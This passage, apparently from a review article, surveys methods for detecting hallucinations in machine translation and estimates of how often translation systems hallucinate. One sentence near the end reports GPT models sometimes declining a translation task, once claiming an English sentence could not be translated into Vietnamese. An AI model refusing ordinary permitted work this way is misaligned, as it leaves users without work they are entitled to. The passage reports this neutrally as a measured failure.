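Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that COMET-QE failed because of its training data. Quality-estimation models learn from human ratings of real translations, and very few of those are completely unrelated to their sources. A model trained this way may learn to tell a good translation from a slightly flawed one without learning how to score an unrelated one. Later results support this explanation. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo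 and colleagues, 2022) reports that CometKiwi, a newer model whose training data included many poor translations and some hallucinations, scored 87.0 on the same collection. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a metric trained partly on artificial hallucinations. Its largest version, used without a reference, scored 90.2 overall and 95.9 for fully detached output. Both newer metrics differ from COMET-QE in other ways too, so the extra examples may not explain the whole improvement, but the results show that COMET-QE's failure was not inherent to quality estimation.

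### Detectors that look for repetition

Two simple rules detect repeated text. The first, for oscillatory hallucinations, flags a translation if its most frequent four-word sequence occurs at least two more times than the most frequent one in the source. The rule compares the two because a German sentence may repeat itself for good reason. It flagged 32 translations in the collection, all of them oscillatory hallucinations. It missed the other 54 oscillatory hallucinations, many of which repeat only a word or a short phrase, as in "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design".

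The second rule flags an output that the model produces for several different sources. The idea is reasonable, since the sentence about friendly, helpful staff is one such output, but only ten of the 47 translations the rule flagged were hallucinations. Another 19 contained other errors, and 18 were correct. The rule can flag correct translations because different German sentences, especially paraphrases, can have the same correct English translation.

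Both rules give only a yes or no, so a developer cannot loosen them to catch more cases. The repeated-sequence rule may still be useful where avoiding false alarms is important.

### Detectors that use attention

Researchers had long suspected that cross-attention weights reveal when a model stops using the source. They watched the attention on a special token that marks the end of the source sentence. This token carries no particular content, so if nearly all the attention goes there, the model might seem to be writing without the source.

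Guerreiro and colleagues tested whether high attention to the end-of-sentence token signals hallucination. They measured the share of attention on this token, averaged over the attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) in the decoder's last layer. Almost all the translations with the highest shares were correct, so attention to this token was a poor sign of hallucination, at least in this model. One possible reason is that the decoder must always attend to something, and an uninformative token may be a harmless choice when it needs little new information for a word.

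A second attention detector measures the proportion of source words that the model mostly ignores, meaning those that receive less than 0.2 total attention over the whole output. Researchers designed it to find the same end-of-sentence pattern, but it did much better, coming second only to model confidence among the detectors that use no reference in the original comparison. It also responds to attention on punctuation and to source words left untranslated, which made it by far the best of the ten detectors at finding omissions. However, it added little to hallucination detection because confidence had flagged nearly all the same hallucinations.

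### Model confidence

The most successful detector without a reference was also the simplest. Sequence log-probability is the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own output. For an output of T words, it is

(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

Suppose a three-word output has word probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The average of their natural logarithms is −0.14. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the average is −1.30, so the detector would treat the second output as more suspicious. The sum is divided by T, the number of words, because each additional word lowers it, and long translations would otherwise tend to look worse than short ones. The score takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates these probabilities as it translates.

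Guerreiro and colleagues found that log-probability caught about as many hallucinations as COMET, although COMET had a human translation to compare with. The AUROC scores were also close, at 83.0 for log-probability and 83.4 for COMET. Surprisingly, log-probability, which the model already computes when it translates, did better than detectors designed specifically for hallucinations.

A word's log-probability can be divided into support from the prefix and support from the source, which suggests why a translation's average log-probability can help detect hallucination. In a good translation, the source makes many of the words more likely than the English prefix alone would. In a translation detached from its source, the source adds little, so the model spreads its probability over everything that would make good English. After "The staff were very", for example, "friendly", "kind" and "attentive"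 all fit, and a source sentence about windows favours none of them. The average log-probability of a detached translation should therefore be lower.

By the same reasoning, confidence should stay high when a model is repeating a phrase in a loop, because the prefix alone makes the next word almost certain. As expected, sequence log-probability was worse at detecting oscillatory hallucinations in tests by Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, with an AUROC of only 71.1, compared with 95.6 for fully detached ones. It is also of little use for finding ordinary mistakes. Dale and colleagues found that the scores of translations with less severe errors had much the same distribution as those of correct translations.

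A related detector measures how stable the output is. Many networks use dropout in training, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, the model gives a somewhat different translation each time. Guerreiro and colleagues generated ten such translations of each source and measured their average similarity to the original output. If the model translates *Schaue um dich herum* as "Look around you", "Look about you" and "Look around", the source probably determines the meaning, which is unlikely if the translations are about unrelated subjects. Low similarity identified a good proportion of the hallucinations, but it required ten extra translations per sentence and still did worse than log-probability. One of the extra translations may also be a good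 replacement for the flagged one.

The tenth detector, from Zhou and colleagues, did badly on natural output, where most of the translations it flagged were correct. They had trained a model to label individual words as hallucinated, using good translations in which they had artificially replaced some of the words. The friendly staff example does not resemble these otherwise sound sentences with small substitutions. The detector did better on mistranslated names, which are similar to the substitutions it was trained on.

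### Measuring how unusual an attention pattern is

The attention detectors described so far look for one particular pattern. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues instead measured how far a translation's attention is from normal. For each source word, they averaged the attention it received over all the output words. These averages sum to one.

Take the three-word source *Es regnet heute* ("It is raining today") and some made-up attention values. In one translation, the three words receive average attention of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. In another they receive 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The first version of the detector measures the distance from a perfectly even pattern, in which each word receives 1/3:

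distance = ½ × (|a₁ − 1/3| + |a₂ − 1/3| + |a₃ − 1/3|)

The distance is ½ × (0.033 + 0.067 + 0.033) = 0.07 for the first translation and ½ × (0.283 + 0.283 + 0.567) = 0.57 for the second. A distance of 0.57 means that 57% of the attention would have to move to other words to make the pattern even. The name "optimal transport" comes from the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move material.

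An even pattern is an arbitrary standard, though, because many good translations concentrate their attention on a few positions. The second version therefore compares the translation's attention pattern with those of other translations from the same model. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues stored the patterns of the 250,000 held-out translations with the best COMET scores. In this version, the difference between two patterns depends on how far attention must move as well as how much, so moving 0.1 by two positions adds 0.2.

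Suppose one of these good translations has the pattern 0.1, 0.1, 0.8. Turning the suspicious translation's pattern (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) into this one requires moving 0.05 from the third word to the second, one position away, and 0.05 to the first, two positions away. The distance between the two patterns is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.15. For a good translation with the pattern 0.3, 0.4, 0.3, the distance would be 0.85. The detector calculates this distance for up to 1,000 good translations and averages the four smallest. If at least four good translations also put most of their attention on the last word, the detector gives the suspicious translation a low score and treats it as normal. This should prevent the kind of false alarm that end-of-sentence attention caused.

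The detector compares each output only with good translations of similar length. If a short source leads to a long, looping output, the good translations it is compared with usually have long sources. Their attention therefore covers many more positions, which makes the looping output easier to detect. Comparing with translations of any length lowered the AUROC from 84.2 to 80.7. The quality of the stored translations mattered less, with an AUROC of 83.3 when they came from the whole held-out set.

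Distance from an even attention pattern was better at detecting fully detached hallucinations, scoring 96.4 compared with 88.2 for distance from good translations, but it scored only 69.8 on oscillatory ones, compared with 87.8. Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues combined the two measures by using the first when its value was extreme and the second otherwise. The combination scored 87.2 overall, compared with 83.4 for sequence log-probability. It still missed some serious failures, such as when the model copied the German sentence into its output, because the model's attention then moved along the source word by word, as it would in a good translation.

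### Comparing meanings directly

Dale and colleagues first tested source contribution as a detector. Across all hallucinations, it was only slightly better than log-probability, with an AUROC of 84.9. For fully detached hallucinations, it reached 98.7, compared with 93.5 for log-probability. The difference is clearer when thresholds are set to catch 90% of the fully detached hallucinations. Of the translations flagged using source contribution, 67% were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability.

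They then tried models, separate from the translation system, that compare the source with the output. A cross-lingual sentence encoder converts a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with the same meaning get similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when they are unrelated. *Schaue um dich herum* should have a high similarity to "Look around you" and a low similarity to "Switches to paused".

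The sentence encoder LaBSE achieved an AUROC of 91.7 for all hallucinations, higher than any signal from inside the translation model. LASER, another encoder, reached only 79.4, which was worse than log-probability. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap to how the encoders were trained. LaBSE was trained to rate a source sentence as more similar to its true translation than to several wrong ones. LASER's training brings translations closer together without ranking them against wrong alternatives. A detached hallucination looks like a fluent English translation of a different source sentence, so LaBSE's training resembled the task of detecting one. COMET-QE's training data contained few translations of that kind.

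Dale and colleagues had similar success with a model for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. Both probabilities are low for a fully detached translation. The method scored 90.9 overall, but its result for each translation was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so it could not grade the severity of errors. It also flagged many omissions, because a complete source does not follow from an incomplete translation. LaBSE ranked severity better, placing fully detached translations below strongly detached ones and both below the rest, but it missed most ordinary errors.

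Comparing the meanings of source and translation has since become a common way to find hallucinations. For instance, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) collects a language model's hallucinations using BLASER 2.0-QE, a model that predicts how close a translation is in meaning to its source.

LaBSE's lead in this comparison may be somewhat inflated. The collection contains the translations with the lowest log-probability, including good ones that log-probability wrongly marked as suspicious. LaBSE was not used to choose translations, so its worst false alarms are included only if another detector also flagged them. Source contribution and the optimal-transport detector have the same advantage. *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (Himmi, Staerman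 and colleagues, 2024) reports results on a later multilingual collection, whose examples were chosen using LaBSE as well as log-probability. There, LaBSE led log-probability by only two points for widely used languages, compared with eight here. The translation model and the definition of hallucination also differed, so the smaller lead may have other causes.

### Different detectors catch different hallucinations

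No detector is best for every type of hallucination. The table gives the AUROC scores that Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues report for the German–English collection.

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity (LaBSE) | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |
| Optimal transport, combined version | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
| Quality estimation (CometKiwi) | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
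| Source contribution | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Ignored source words | 79.4 | 95.8 | 77.4 | 59.5 |

Almost every method detects fully detached translations easily, except quality estimation, which does best on loops. A loop may keep several of the right words, so its meaning can still look fairly close to the source. In one example, a sentence about the Pearl Index becomes a chain of statements that the term refers to itself. Strongly detached translations are harder for most detectors to identify, as they were for the human annotators.

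Since the detectors have different weaknesses, Himmi and colleagues put the scores of six of them on a common scale and took a weighted sum, which reached an AUROC of 94.1. The best pair reached 93.3, but the researchers chose that pair by its performance on the labelled data. Combining only the three internal signals gave 89.1, less than LaBSE alone.

A detector with a good AUROC score can still raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the hallucinations in the collection, a developer using log-probability would also flag 59% of the other translations. With LaBSE this falls to 27%, and with all six detectors to 17%. These rates don't apply directly to everyday use, because at least one detector had also marked the other translations in the collection as suspicious. Ordinary translations should cause fewer false alarms, but hallucinations are also much rarer among them, so most flagged translations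 could still be free of hallucination.

### What one language pair can show

If nearly all the translations with the most attention on the end-of-sentence token are correct in one ordinary German–English system, researchers can't assume that such attention indicates hallucination in other systems. Finding the best detector from a single model is much harder, because the ranking depends on the kinds of hallucination that the model produces.

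Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues showed this with two other language pairs. They had no hallucination labels for these, so they counted a translation as hallucinated if at least two of three annotators had given it the lowest possible quality score. Nearly all the Romanian–English hallucinations were fully detached, and sequence log-probability had an AUROC of 92.0. Nearly all the Nepali–English ones were oscillatory, and the AUROC of sequence log-probability fell to 26.4. This is well below chance, so the model usually assigned higher probability to its loops than to its other translations. The Nepali result comes from only 30 hallucinations, but the drop is very large and fits the idea that a repetitive prefix makes the next word easy to predict. The distance from good translations still had an AUROC of 90.2.

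The mix of types also varies in larger systems. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) found that loops were less common and detached output more common for languages with little training data than for widely used languages. A detector that does well on German may also depend on an outside model trained on a lot of German. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors across 18 translation directions and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely failed to hold. The optimal-transport detector performed close to chance.

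The 118 fully detached hallucinations in the German–English collection include only 44 different English outputs, because the model produced some of them for many source sentences. The scores for this type are therefore based on fewer distinct failures than the count suggests.

Model size may matter most when the signal is confidence. A small model seems to become less certain when its output departs from the source, but a stronger one might write fluent, unsupported text with high confidence. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, found some evidence for this in eight systems that translate Sinhala into English. They trained a separate detector to flag unsupported words and compared its results with each system's confidence. In the weakest systems, flagged translations tended to have low confidence, with rank correlations of about −0.4. In the two systems with the fewest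 flags, the correlations were only about −0.1, so most of the remaining flags fell on translations in which the model was fairly confident. The researchers had no human labels for these translations, and some of the flags are probably false alarms caused by harmless paraphrases. The weaker correlations could therefore reflect a drop in the detector's accuracy rather than a rise in confident hallucinations.

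## Can the unsupported words themselves be found, in many languages and in the output of language models?

A single score for a whole translation can prompt an editor to check it, but it does not show which words to check. It also works badly when the error is small. In the Dutch sentence that attributed a missile programme to North Korea, two of the twenty words were added, so they barely affect an average over the sentence. Vasileva and Sim found that LaBSE, the sentence encoder that did best on the German–English collection, could not reliably catch such additions. An alternative is to decide for each word of the output whether the source supports it.

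### Learning from manufactured errors

Zhou and colleagues wanted to train a classifier to find hallucinated words, but almost no translations had those words already marked, so they made their own labelled examples. Suppose a Chinese sentence has the English translation "Mike goes to the bookshop". They first delete part of the English, leaving "… goes to the bookshop". BART, a language model trained to restore damaged text, then fills the gap without access to the Chinese, and might produce "Jerry happily goes to the bookshop". A program finds the smallest set of word changes that turns the original sentence into the new one. The changed words, "Jerry" and "happily", get the label 1 for hallucinated, and the rest get 0. Finally, a multilingual language model called XLM-R is trained to predict these labels from the Chinese sentence and the altered English one.

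During training, XLM-R also received the human translation, so it might have learned just to compare two English sentences. To discourage this, Zhou and colleagues randomly dropped 30% of the human translation's words and made the altered sentences from a translation system's output rather than from the human translation. Once trained, the detector works without a human translation.

They tested it on their 250 annotated patent and Covid-19 sentences. Precision is the share of the detector's marks that match the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' marks that the detector finds. F1 combines the two:

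F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the output of a standard Transformer, the detector had a precision of 64% and a recall of 67%, for an F1 of 66%. On the output of a second system, built from a model pretrained on text in many languages, its F1 was only 42%. The second system hallucinated less (11% of its words, versus 18%), and high precision is harder to reach when there are fewer errors to find. A simpler method, which marks every English word that a word-alignment program cannot match to a Chinese one, had F1 scores of only 29% and 10% on the two systems.

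### Why manufactured errors can mislead

When Guerreiro and colleagues ran this detector on natural German–English output, most of the translations it flagged were correct. One likely reason is that hallucinations were much rarer there than in the output Zhou and colleagues had used, which came from systems working outside their usual fields. False alarms would then outnumber the real cases even if their rate was low.

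The training labels are another likely reason, because a changed word is not always a wrong one. To train their Sinhala–English detector, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke corrupted good English translations by swapping names, altering numbers, substituting antonyms, exchanging subject and object, or having a model rewrite the sentence with a lot of randomness. The detector reached an F1 of 84% on unseen corrupted sentences. But in some training examples, "stated" was labelled a hallucination where the original had "said", and on real translations the detector repeatedly flagged harmless synonyms. It can also flag a translation for supplying the subject of a sentence, which English needs but colloquial Sinhala often leaves out.

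A detector trained on corrupted text might learn to recognise tampered English without using the source. To check, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke trained a version on the English alone. It still reached 62%, so the corruptions do leave traces that a detector can exploit. The full detector nevertheless depended on the Sinhala. It flagged every good translation paired with the wrong source sentence, compared with 4.5% of those paired with the right one. Training on corrupted sentences can therefore prepare a detector to recognise output fully detached from its source, at least when some of the corruptions rewrite most of the sentence. The detector's precision on natural translations remains unknown.

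### Eighteen translation directions

For *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in natural output from the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model. The dataset covers nine language pairs, each translated in both directions, for a total of 18 directions. Five pairs combine English with a language that has plenty of training data (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish), and three combine it with a language that has little (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). The ninth is Spanish and Yoruba, for which the model had seen no translations in training. Because NLLB rarely hallucinates, the researchers added noisy text, such as comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and oversampled translations that existing detectors scored badly.

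The translators marked hallucinated words in the output and omitted words in the source, and graded each case as covering one or two words, three or more, or nearly the whole sentence. They counted a suspect word as a hallucination rather than a mistranslation only if it shared no category of meaning with any source word, had no semantic connection to one, and could not plausibly have come from one. By this standard "Jerry" for "Mike" is a mistranslation, because both are names, but Zhou and colleagues count it as a hallucination. Because the definitions differ, a detector's score on one collection is a poor predictor of its score on the other.

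For whole sentences, Dale and colleagues measured how often a detector correctly picked the more severe of two cases, so guessing scores 50%, as with AUROC. The best detectors averaged 89% on hallucinations in the well-resourced languages and 79% in the others. Log-probability and LaBSE both worked well for the well-resourced languages. For the others, most detectors that rely on an outside model did much worse, and the natural language inference model, which had done well on German–English, fell close to chance. These models had probably seen too little Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba to compare meanings.

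Among the detectors from the earlier studies, log-probability performed best across languages. The advantage that LaBSE and source contribution had in German–English did not generalise. BLASER 2.0-QE, a newer detector that compares meanings, matched the best of them on well-resourced languages and beat them on the rest. The best way to detect omissions was to measure how much each source word contributed to the output, because a word that contributes very little has probably not been translated.

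The word-level tests used only signals from inside the translation model, because training a detector like Zhou and colleagues' for so many languages would have been very laborious. One signal was a word's log-probability. Another was the difference between that and its log-probability with an empty source, which measures what the source adds. In well-resourced languages, this difference identified hallucinated words better than ordinary log-probability did. A third signal, source contribution, did better still, although log-probability had been the stronger signal for whole sentences. Combining the signals improved the results noticeably, perhaps because log-probability picks out words mainly near the start of a sentence and source contribution picks out words near the end. That pattern would make sense, since later words have a longer prefix to draw on.

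Dale and colleagues also compared detectors on translations from a deliberately disturbed model and concluded that such results were unlikely to apply to natural errors. Their own results come from a single translation model.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also detect hallucinations if a researcher gives it the source and the translation and asks whether the translation contains one. Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues (2024) tried this on whole sentences from HalOmi. According to Vasileva and Sim's summary, language models not specifically trained for the task outperformed BLASER-QE on well-resourced languages but only matched it on the others. Like other outside detectors, language models seem to work best in languages with a lot of text to learn from.

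Finding the exact words is harder. In a 2024 competition to mark translation errors, language models still did worse than smaller encoder models built for quality estimation, according to *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). Language models have since improved. In *Quantifying Translation Errors* (2026), professionals marked errors in 225 items across nine target languages. GPT-5.2 matched their marks most closely, with an average F1 of 55%, ahead of three other language models and the largest version of xCOMET. The marks cover every kind of translation error, so this F1 doesn't measure hallucination detection alone.

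In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested newer detectors on 479 of the translations that Zhou and colleagues' annotators had marked. GPT-5-mini, given only instructions, had the highest F1, at 43.5%. The next best, a smaller language model fine-tuned on manufactured errors, reached 41.1%. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5-mini scored 33.1%. Reasoning slightly lowered the small model Qwen3-4B's score on translation, from 34.7% to 33.8%, although Huang and Lane describe it as helpful for every model and task.

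These scores are lower than the 66% that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2020, but the two studies calculate F1 differently. Zhou and colleagues calculated one score over all the words, while Huang and Lane calculated a score for each translation and averaged them. If a translation contains no hallucination and the detector wrongly marks one word, that translation scores zero, which lowers Huang and Lane's average. In a single score over all the words, the same mistake is one false alarm among thousands.

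The choice of scoring rule can change which detector looks best. *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) ranks systems that mark translation errors under several rules. When all the marks were pooled, the language model Qwen3 235B came fifth if its marks had to match the human ones exactly and first if partial overlap counted. When each translation was scored separately and the scores were averaged, it came no higher than tenth under any rule. Perrella and colleagues recommend pooling the marks and giving partial credit for overlap.

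### Two or three added words

Vasileva and Sim compared two detectors for the short, fluent additions that language models make. The first was their translation company's quality estimator, which was trained to predict quality ratings using about 850,000 translations in 29 language pairs. They trained it further on translations with manufactured additions in 13 language pairs so that it would score such translations lower.

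The second detector uses word alignment, which links each word of the output to its counterpart in the source. The aligner does this by comparing embeddings of the words in the two languages. The detector then goes through the output and flags it if at least two words in a row have no link. Here is an alignment, done by hand, for part of the sentence about missiles:

| Dutch output | English source |
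|---|---|
| het | its |
| nucleaire | nuclear |
| en | and |
| ballistische | ballistic |
| raketprogramma | missile program |
| van | no counterpart |
| Noord-Korea | no counterpart |
| vormt | represents |

"Van Noord-Korea" ("of North Korea") is a run of two unlinked words, so the detector flags the sentence and shows an editor where the problem is. A single unlinked word is not enough to flag a sentence, because many correct translations contain one. This may be why Zhou and colleagues got poor results from marking every unlinked word. The rule detects only additions. If a translation has "Jerry" where the source has "Mike", an aligner may well link the two names, and the detector will then miss the error.

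The table gives precision and recall for flagging whole translations in four of Vasileva and Sim's test sets.

| Test set | Translations with additions | Quality estimator (precision / recall) | Word alignment (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small additions, English–Italian | 22 of 197 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
| Output of an automatic editing system | 22 of 44 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
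| Problems seen during development | 239 of 955 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Public competition data | 54 of 4,901 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |

The quality estimator was nearly always right when it flagged something, but it missed most of the small additions. Word alignment found 17 of the 22 but also raised 59 false alarms. Neither detector was best on every set. The high scores on the competition data are partly due to how Vasileva and Sim selected it. They took the additions from translations that human raters had scored at 10 or below out of 100, many of which were refusals to translate, and the good examples from translations with a perfect score.

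In the English–Italian set, alignment wrongly flagged 59 of 175 good translations, or about a third. It also missed five additions. According to Vasileva and Sim, each was a single word, such as one describing a view of the sea as "breathtaking". In ordinary use the proportion of good translations would be higher. If one translation in a hundred contained a small addition, the detector would find about 77 of the additions in 10,000 translations, but it would also flag more than 3,300 good ones. Requiring three unlinked words in a row would reduce the false alarms but miss additions like "van Noord-Korea".

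### When the added words belong there

An aligner cannot distinguish invention from explicitation, the clarifying words that a good translator adds. When a language model translated "Biden's DOJ" into Italian as *il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden* ("Biden's Department of Justice"), the detector flagged the three words *di Giustizia di*. If it links *Dipartimento* to "DOJ" and *Biden* to "Biden's", no English words are left to match the three in between. The pattern is the same as for North Korea, but "DOJ" means Department of Justice, while "its" does not mean North Korea's. Recognising that difference requires knowing what the words mean as well as which ones correspond.

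Vasileva and Sim checked the 59 false alarms and found that only three were strictly explicitation. Many of the others came from the aligner or from differences between the languages. In one, where children "get" 56 toy pieces, the Italian has *avranno a disposizione* ("will have at their disposal"), a normal translation with more words than the aligner could link to "get". The proportion of explicitation might be higher today, because the Italian translations in this set date from 2023 and the clearest examples of explicitation come from newer models.

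Human annotators can make the same mistake as the aligner. One English source in HalOmi mentions a former US "Speaker of the House", and the Spanish translation gives the chamber's full name, *Cámara de Representantes* (House of Representatives). The annotators marked *de Representantes* as hallucinated, and Dale and colleagues list the translation among those their detectors failed to catch, though the detectors were arguably right not to flag it.

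### More labels, and better ones

Detectors have had few human labels to learn from. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a much larger collection of 350,959 samples in 38 language pairs. Professional translators marked the hallucinated spans under strict quality checks. Each pair has about 8,000 to 10,000 samples, divided into training, development and test sets. Researchers can therefore train a detector on translators' judgements for each pair instead of treating every word that BART changed as an error.

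Disagreements about where an error begins and ends remain even in a larger collection. *Enoki* (2026) points out that annotators frequently mark a whole phrase when only a word or two in it is unsupported. A detector that marks just those words then loses points for being more precise than the annotator. Huang and Lane found a related problem across the six tasks in their benchmark, which include translation, summarising and question answering. GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with about 75% of the spans that humans had marked. GPT-5.4 examined the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely and attributed 64% of them to errors by the human annotators. No human expert confirmed those judgements, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

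*MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that human error labels became more accurate when the original annotator or another one revised them. Starting from a good language model's labels also gave better results than starting from unmarked text, and took no additional human work. In hallucination research, however, annotators might accept a fluent addition that the model left unmarked, and the resulting test set would then favour detectors that also miss it.

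## How often do translation systems hallucinate?

Published hallucination rates for translation range from about 0.01% to 84%. The high rates come from deliberately difficult inputs, from languages or subjects that were rare in the model's training data, or from definitions that also include other kinds of mistake. On ordinary text in widely used languages, most measured rates are below 0.5%, which is low enough to be difficult to measure.

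### Counting something rare

If a system hallucinates in 0.04% of its translations, a researcher needs about 250,000 translations to expect 100 cases. Even then, chance alone could move the count by 20 in either direction. Many standard test sets have only about 2,000 sentences. On a set that size, the system would produce 0.8 hallucinations on average, and there is a 45% chance that it would produce none. Finding none in 2,000 sentences is compatible with any rate up to about 0.15%.

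Nobody can read 250,000 translations closely, so researchers rely on detectors, but these are less reliable when hallucinations are rare. If 400 of a million translations are hallucinations, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest will find 320 hallucinations and raise about 4,000 false alarms, so only 7% of its flags will be correct. Reporting the share of flagged translations as the hallucination rate would give 0.43%, about eleven times the true figure. For a language pair with a true rate of 10%, 96% of the flags from a detector with the same error rates would be correct, and the share it flagged (8.4%) would be slightly too low.

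A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* uses one and reports rates of 0.01% to 0.46% for the translation model ALMA-7B-R. The detector flagged 47 of 500,000 German translations, and native speakers confirmed 87% of these as severe errors, which leaves about six false alarms. However, such a threshold probably misses many hallucinations that keep some of the source's meaning, so the true rates may be higher.

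Estimates of the hallucination rate can be very uncertain without human labels. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran their Sinhala–English detector on 1,485 translations from a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, and it flagged 129 (8.7%). Only 36 of those (2.4% of the total) also had a suspiciously low similarity to the source according to LaBSE. Nobody has checked whether the other 93 are false alarms or fluent additions that leave the overall meaning intact.

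### A hundred language pairs in 2023

The broadest survey of natural hallucinations, *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, covers models that are now several years old. Most of it concerns M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder models for 100 languages. It also includes tests of SMaLL100, a small model distilled from (trained to imitate) the largest M2M model.

Each model translated about 2,000 sentences of Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. The researchers counted a translation as a hallucination if it had an extremely low source contribution or repeated a four-word sequence too often. They excluded translations that other measures rated as good. The table gives the average rates from the 2023 preprint, grouped by how much training data each language had.

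| Model | Parameters | Little data (median in brackets) | Moderate data | Plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.35% (0.57%) | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.20% (2.86%) | 0.254% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.53% (1.42%) | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.22% (2.19%) | 0.034% | 0.000% |

For languages with little data, the average is a poor guide to any particular language. The large model's average rate across the 16 directions was 11%, but its median was 2.2%. Eight directions therefore had rates of about 2.2% or lower, and the other eight must have averaged at least 20%.

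The figures for well-resourced languages depend on very few sentences. Ten directions with 2,000 sentences each give 20,000 translations, so a rate of 0.025% means five hallucinations, and the four models produced only eight between them. The detector's settings also influenced these rates, because the researchers chose the source-contribution threshold to pick out the lowest 0.02% of scores on other well-resourced test data, a figure they took from earlier estimates of the natural rate. Rates near 0.02% are therefore unsurprising, but the gap between 0.02% and 11% is far too large for this choice to explain.

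The rate also depended on direction. Across all languages, the small M2M model hallucinated in 6.2% of translations out of English and 1.8% of translations into it. For the large model, the rate was lower out of English, at 3.2%, but higher into English, at 2.5%. The researchers' conclusion that larger models in the family hallucinate less therefore holds for the averages in the table but not for translation into English. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations in some directions that do not involve English, such as Romanian to Armenian and Afrikaans to Zulu, for which it had seen few or no examples in training.

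M2M did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text. By contrast, the models that Müller and colleagues trained only on medical text had an average hallucination rate of 35% on text from other fields. The researchers who tested M2M suggest that its training data, more than seven billion sentence pairs from the web, covered so many subjects that medicine was not really a new field.

More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained words from a list of toxic terms. Different models produced very similar toxic sentences for many different sources, and the researchers found exact matches among the translations in the training data. SMaLL100 hallucinated much less overall than the model it had learned from, but it still reproduced some of that model's toxic sentences.

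SMaLL100's low rate is surprising for the smallest model in the study. Its training data had the same number of examples for every language pair, so the common languages did not dominate. Its decoder also has only three layers, compared with twelve in M2M, which may make it depend more on the encoder's representation of the source. The researchers did not test these explanations separately. They also warn that SMaLL100's translations were not necessarily better. Because the detector flags translations with low source contribution, a model that relies heavily on the source can translate it badly and still have a low hallucination rate.

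The survey could not measure natural hallucination rates for ChatGPT and GPT-4 because measuring source contribution requires access to a model's internal calculations. Instead, the researchers added spelling mistakes, stray words and capitalisation errors to the source and looked for sharp drops in translation quality. The GPT models rarely repeated text in a loop. They more often wrote in the wrong language, added material or declined the task, as when one replied that an English sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese. Almost all of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked the model again, so they do not show that the model was unable to translate the sentence.

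### A test made of known failures

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces HalloMTBench, a test set built around the failures of language models, and divides hallucinations into two classes. Instruction detachment covers text left untranslated and text in the wrong language, such as a Chinese translation when the user asked for Japanese. Source detachment covers repetition and invented additions. For example, the Chinese translation of a sentence about somebody getting a television box for upstairs adds that they bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

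To collect examples, the researchers had four commercial models translate about four million English sentences from the web and from translation competitions into 11 widely used languages, which produced some 16 million translations. Three language models judged each translation, and professional linguists then reviewed those that at least two of the models had flagged as hallucinations. The final collection has 5,435 confirmed hallucinations, which gives a rough natural rate of 0.03%, or about one in every 3,000 translations. The true rate is probably higher because the three models missed an unknown number of hallucinations.

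Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the sources of those 5,435 translations. The hallucination rates ranged from 33.2% for GPT-4o-mini to 84.0% for Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance. These rates don't estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use, because the test included only sentences on which at least one model had already failed. A model's rate therefore reflects how much its failures overlap with those earlier ones. For example, if two models each hallucinate on one ordinary sentence in 3,000, a test made from the first model's failures would give the second a rate near zero if they fail on completely different sentences, and 100% if they fail on the same ones.

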